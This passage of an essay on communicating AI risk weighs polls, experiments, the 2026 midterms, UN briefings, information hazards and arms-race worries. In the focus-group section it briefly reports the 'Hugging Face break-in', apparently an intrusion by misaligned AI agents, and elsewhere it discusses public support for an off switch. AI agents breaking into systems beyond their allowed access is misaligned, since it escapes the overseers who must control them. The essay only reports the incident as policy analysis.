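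Changing beliefs is the easiest step, at least for a short time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on whether AI could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the probability rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges and it jumped from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

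The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The results show that newcomers can change their minds in an hour, but not that their new estimates are more accurate.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that experts' warnings of extinction have made the public more interested in regulation. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a related test with 1,063 participants, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least.

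A real incident may persuade people of AI's risks better than a prediction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages as they heard them. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about, and both groups took catastrophic risks much more seriously. The groups were small and there was no control. The story was also about misaligned agents, not criminals, so people persuaded by it might ask for better containment of AI and give little thought to misuse.

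Political statements about AI can increase public demand for intervention without making people more willing to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and jobs, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 percentage points and lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 percentage points.

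About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did, or one in 14 of those who had said they would. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. The experiment has not been peer reviewed, was about jobs, and took place before the incidents of 2026. Still, it is good evidence that a single message is not enough to build a political movement.

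Polls show wide support for AI rules in the United States. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and made people choose between options it had written, so the survey is better evidence that most voters support an off switch than of the exact percentage. The question also mentioned no drawbacks, which made an off switch easier to favour.

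These polls measure what people prefer, but not which issues decide their vote. Much of the anger about AI is about issues other than misuse. Birnbaum and Allison report in *Data centres to deepfakes* that voters blame AI for higher electricity bills and fear for their jobs. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 Americans in early 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

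### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants the AI race to slow down, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres.

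The evidence that AI decided many races is weak, because the Democrats gained almost everywhere, including where AI was hardly an issue. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, notes that voters were wary of AI but did not rank it among their main concerns. The industry's opponents also lost an important primary in June, when Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI safety, was defeated after an industry-funded group spent $8 million against him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

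Voters had their most direct say on data centres. Local measures to restrict them usually passed, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of these measures were in Ohio and that some only changed planning rules. Such measures do almost nothing to prevent misuse. If they push construction abroad, they could make monitoring harder, because inspectors would need the cooperation of more governments.

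Even a Congress that wants strict AI rules may be unable to pass them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

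Wiblin suggests ways around the veto. Congress could attach AI measures to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to block, or question company staff under oath. It could also start with measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies. Both that requirement and mandatory incident reports would directly reduce misuse. Voters angry about electricity bills may therefore have elected legislators who will pass useful laws against misuse, but it is equally possible that they will concentrate on electricity.

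A calculation with invented numbers shows what a public campaign might be worth. Suppose it has a 50% chance of noticeably changing beliefs. If it does, there is a 20% chance that this changes who holds power, then a 30% chance that the new leaders pass a law, and then a 50% chance that the law works. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. If the law would prevent $10 billion of harm, the campaign is worth $150 million, far more than most campaigns cost. But an equal chance of leading to a law that does $10 billion of damage would cancel the benefit.

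### Teaching officials directly

Some campaigners try to educate people in power rather than voters. The Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, has done this for AGI at the United Nations. Its head, Jerome Glenn, chaired a panel of nine experts that reported in 2025 to a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. The panel included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese scholar Xue Lan.

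*Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) explains that the council wanted the panel to concentrate on AGI because earlier UN work had mostly dealt with narrower AI. The panel warned that AGI could help states and terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or attack power grids and hospitals. It proposed a global observatory to give early warnings, a certification system for secure AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

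Glenn also published a book that year. It includes answers from 55 experts and public figures to 22 questions about AGI, and an assessment of 40 possible rules by people from 47 countries. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says the book should make the subject accessible to policymakers and the public.

On 16 March 2026 more than thirty people from think tanks, universities and civil society, including a co-president of the Club of Rome, published an open letter to the UN. They asked for a special session of the General Assembly devoted entirely to AGI, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). Glenn argued that the UN's scientific panel on AI would take a year to produce its first findings, and that AI would have advanced by several generations in that time.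 But the panel published a preliminary report less than four months later.

Nobody has shown that the letter or Glenn's reports changed any government's policy. Their proposals resemble what 22 leaders asked for in September, but those leaders had many other sources, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in between. Briefing officials skips the most uncertain step in the chain, the election, and costs little. The campaign group ControlAI says it has briefed more than 70 lawmakers. But officials who have learned about a danger may still do nothing if no voters are asking them to act.

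### When a warning helps the attacker

The strongest objection to public education is that attackers learn from it too. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of his types matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
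- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop without further details. Knowing that something is possible can be enough.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and a warning tells an attacker which ones are worth trying.

Al-Qaeda's files contain an example of an attention hazard. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that had apparently belonged to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. It held a message about biological and chemical weapons that Zawahiri had sent Atif on 15 April 1999. Despite their extreme danger, Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying repeatedly that they were easy to make. The following month the two men started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

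The message does not prove that the warnings caused the programme. In 1998, Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) traces the work to a longstanding ambition. Former CIA director George Tenet thought Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. These accounts are compatible, since al-Qaeda may have wanted such a weapon all along and learned from the warnings which kind to try.

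The warnings were also misleading. Officials had encouraged al-Qaeda by exaggerating how easy such weapons were to make. The group's first scientist could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax, and its programme never produced a weapon. A more accurate warning that mentioned how hard they are to make might have appealed less to terrorists. AGI could weaken this argument by removing some of the difficulty.

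A common answer is to tell people that a danger exists but not how it works. People can demand that DNA companies screen their orders without knowing how to make a pathogen. This rule would block most data hazards, where specific details enable harm, but it works badly against attention hazards, where pointing out a danger is enough to raise the risk.

In November 1997 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The Combating Terrorism Center mentions this as a possible source of Zawahiri's interest. Cohen kept to the rule, because he did not explain how to grow or spread anthrax. But he named the agent, the amount and a suitable target, and told any terrorist watching that the result would be spectacular.

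The rule also fails when the idea is the hard part. The scientists who adapted a drug-discovery model to search for poisons could create a risk without publishing any molecules, because other specialists could learn most of what they needed from the news that it had worked.

A better test is whether the audience needs a detail to protect itself or choose a policy. Cohen could have said that a biological attack might kill many people and that hospitals needed vaccines and better ways to detect an attack. Doctors did need to know about anthrax specifically so they could recognise its symptoms, but he could have told them through medical channels. His version probably worked better on television, and the focus groups suggest that people respond to concrete cases. Campaigners can give concrete cases with less risk of informing attackers by using past incidents that attackers already know about.

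Withholding a public warning can also do harm. Suppose two groups a year would attempt an attack, each with a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.2. A public warning inspires a third group but also leads to precautions. If the precautions cut each group's chance to 5%, the expected number falls to 0.15, but if they cut it only to 8%, the number rises to 0.24. A warning is therefore worth giving if it leads to good defences, and hard to justify if nobody can do much about the danger.

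Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an attacker may conclude that a hidden idea is valuable. He also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders often defend secrecy because it gives them power. An AI company could likewise call an embarrassing test result an information hazard. Someone outside the company should be able to see what it withholds and check the reason.

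### Arms races, hasty laws and one-sided campaigns

Alarm about AGI can make governments want it sooner. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that produced one, although Germany never came close to building one. Telling voters that AGI could be a devastating weapon might similarly lead them to demand that their country get it before China does.

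In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He argues that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. He is partly right, but the main agreements came only after years of racing and the Cuban missile crisis. The Engagious groups offer some encouragement, since most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not bind China still supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners can therefore reduce the danger by presenting the risk as one both countries face.

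Fear can also produce bad law. Wiblin expects that after an incident much worse than the Hugging Face incident, angry voters would want to punish AI companies, and legislators who know little about AI would unite behind a simple slogan. Congress passed the Patriot Act in such a mood. Wiblin concludes that people should draft careful laws now, while they have time. This is good advice, though frightened legislators may ignore those drafts. An expiry date on whatever law they pass would give them a chance to correct its mistakes.

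Another criticism is that campaigns try to persuade people more than inform them. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber because it tested poorly, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which tested better. The change did not depend on which claim was true. The industry's supporters do this too. Gold describes a pro-AI group's advertisement that supported a Texas candidate without mentioning AI directly.

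A public education campaign can reasonably choose the true facts that its audience will find easiest to understand, as teachers do, but it becomes manipulative when people would change their minds on learning what it left out. Glenn, for example, writes that half of AI researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from failing to control AI. The figure appears to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. That survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment without extinction, and only some of the 738 respondents answered it. A reader who knew this might still be worried, but would treat the number with more caution.

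Some critics also fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, as *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, even after reading about catastrophe. Campaigners can therefore warn about engineered pandemics without reducing public concern about fraud.
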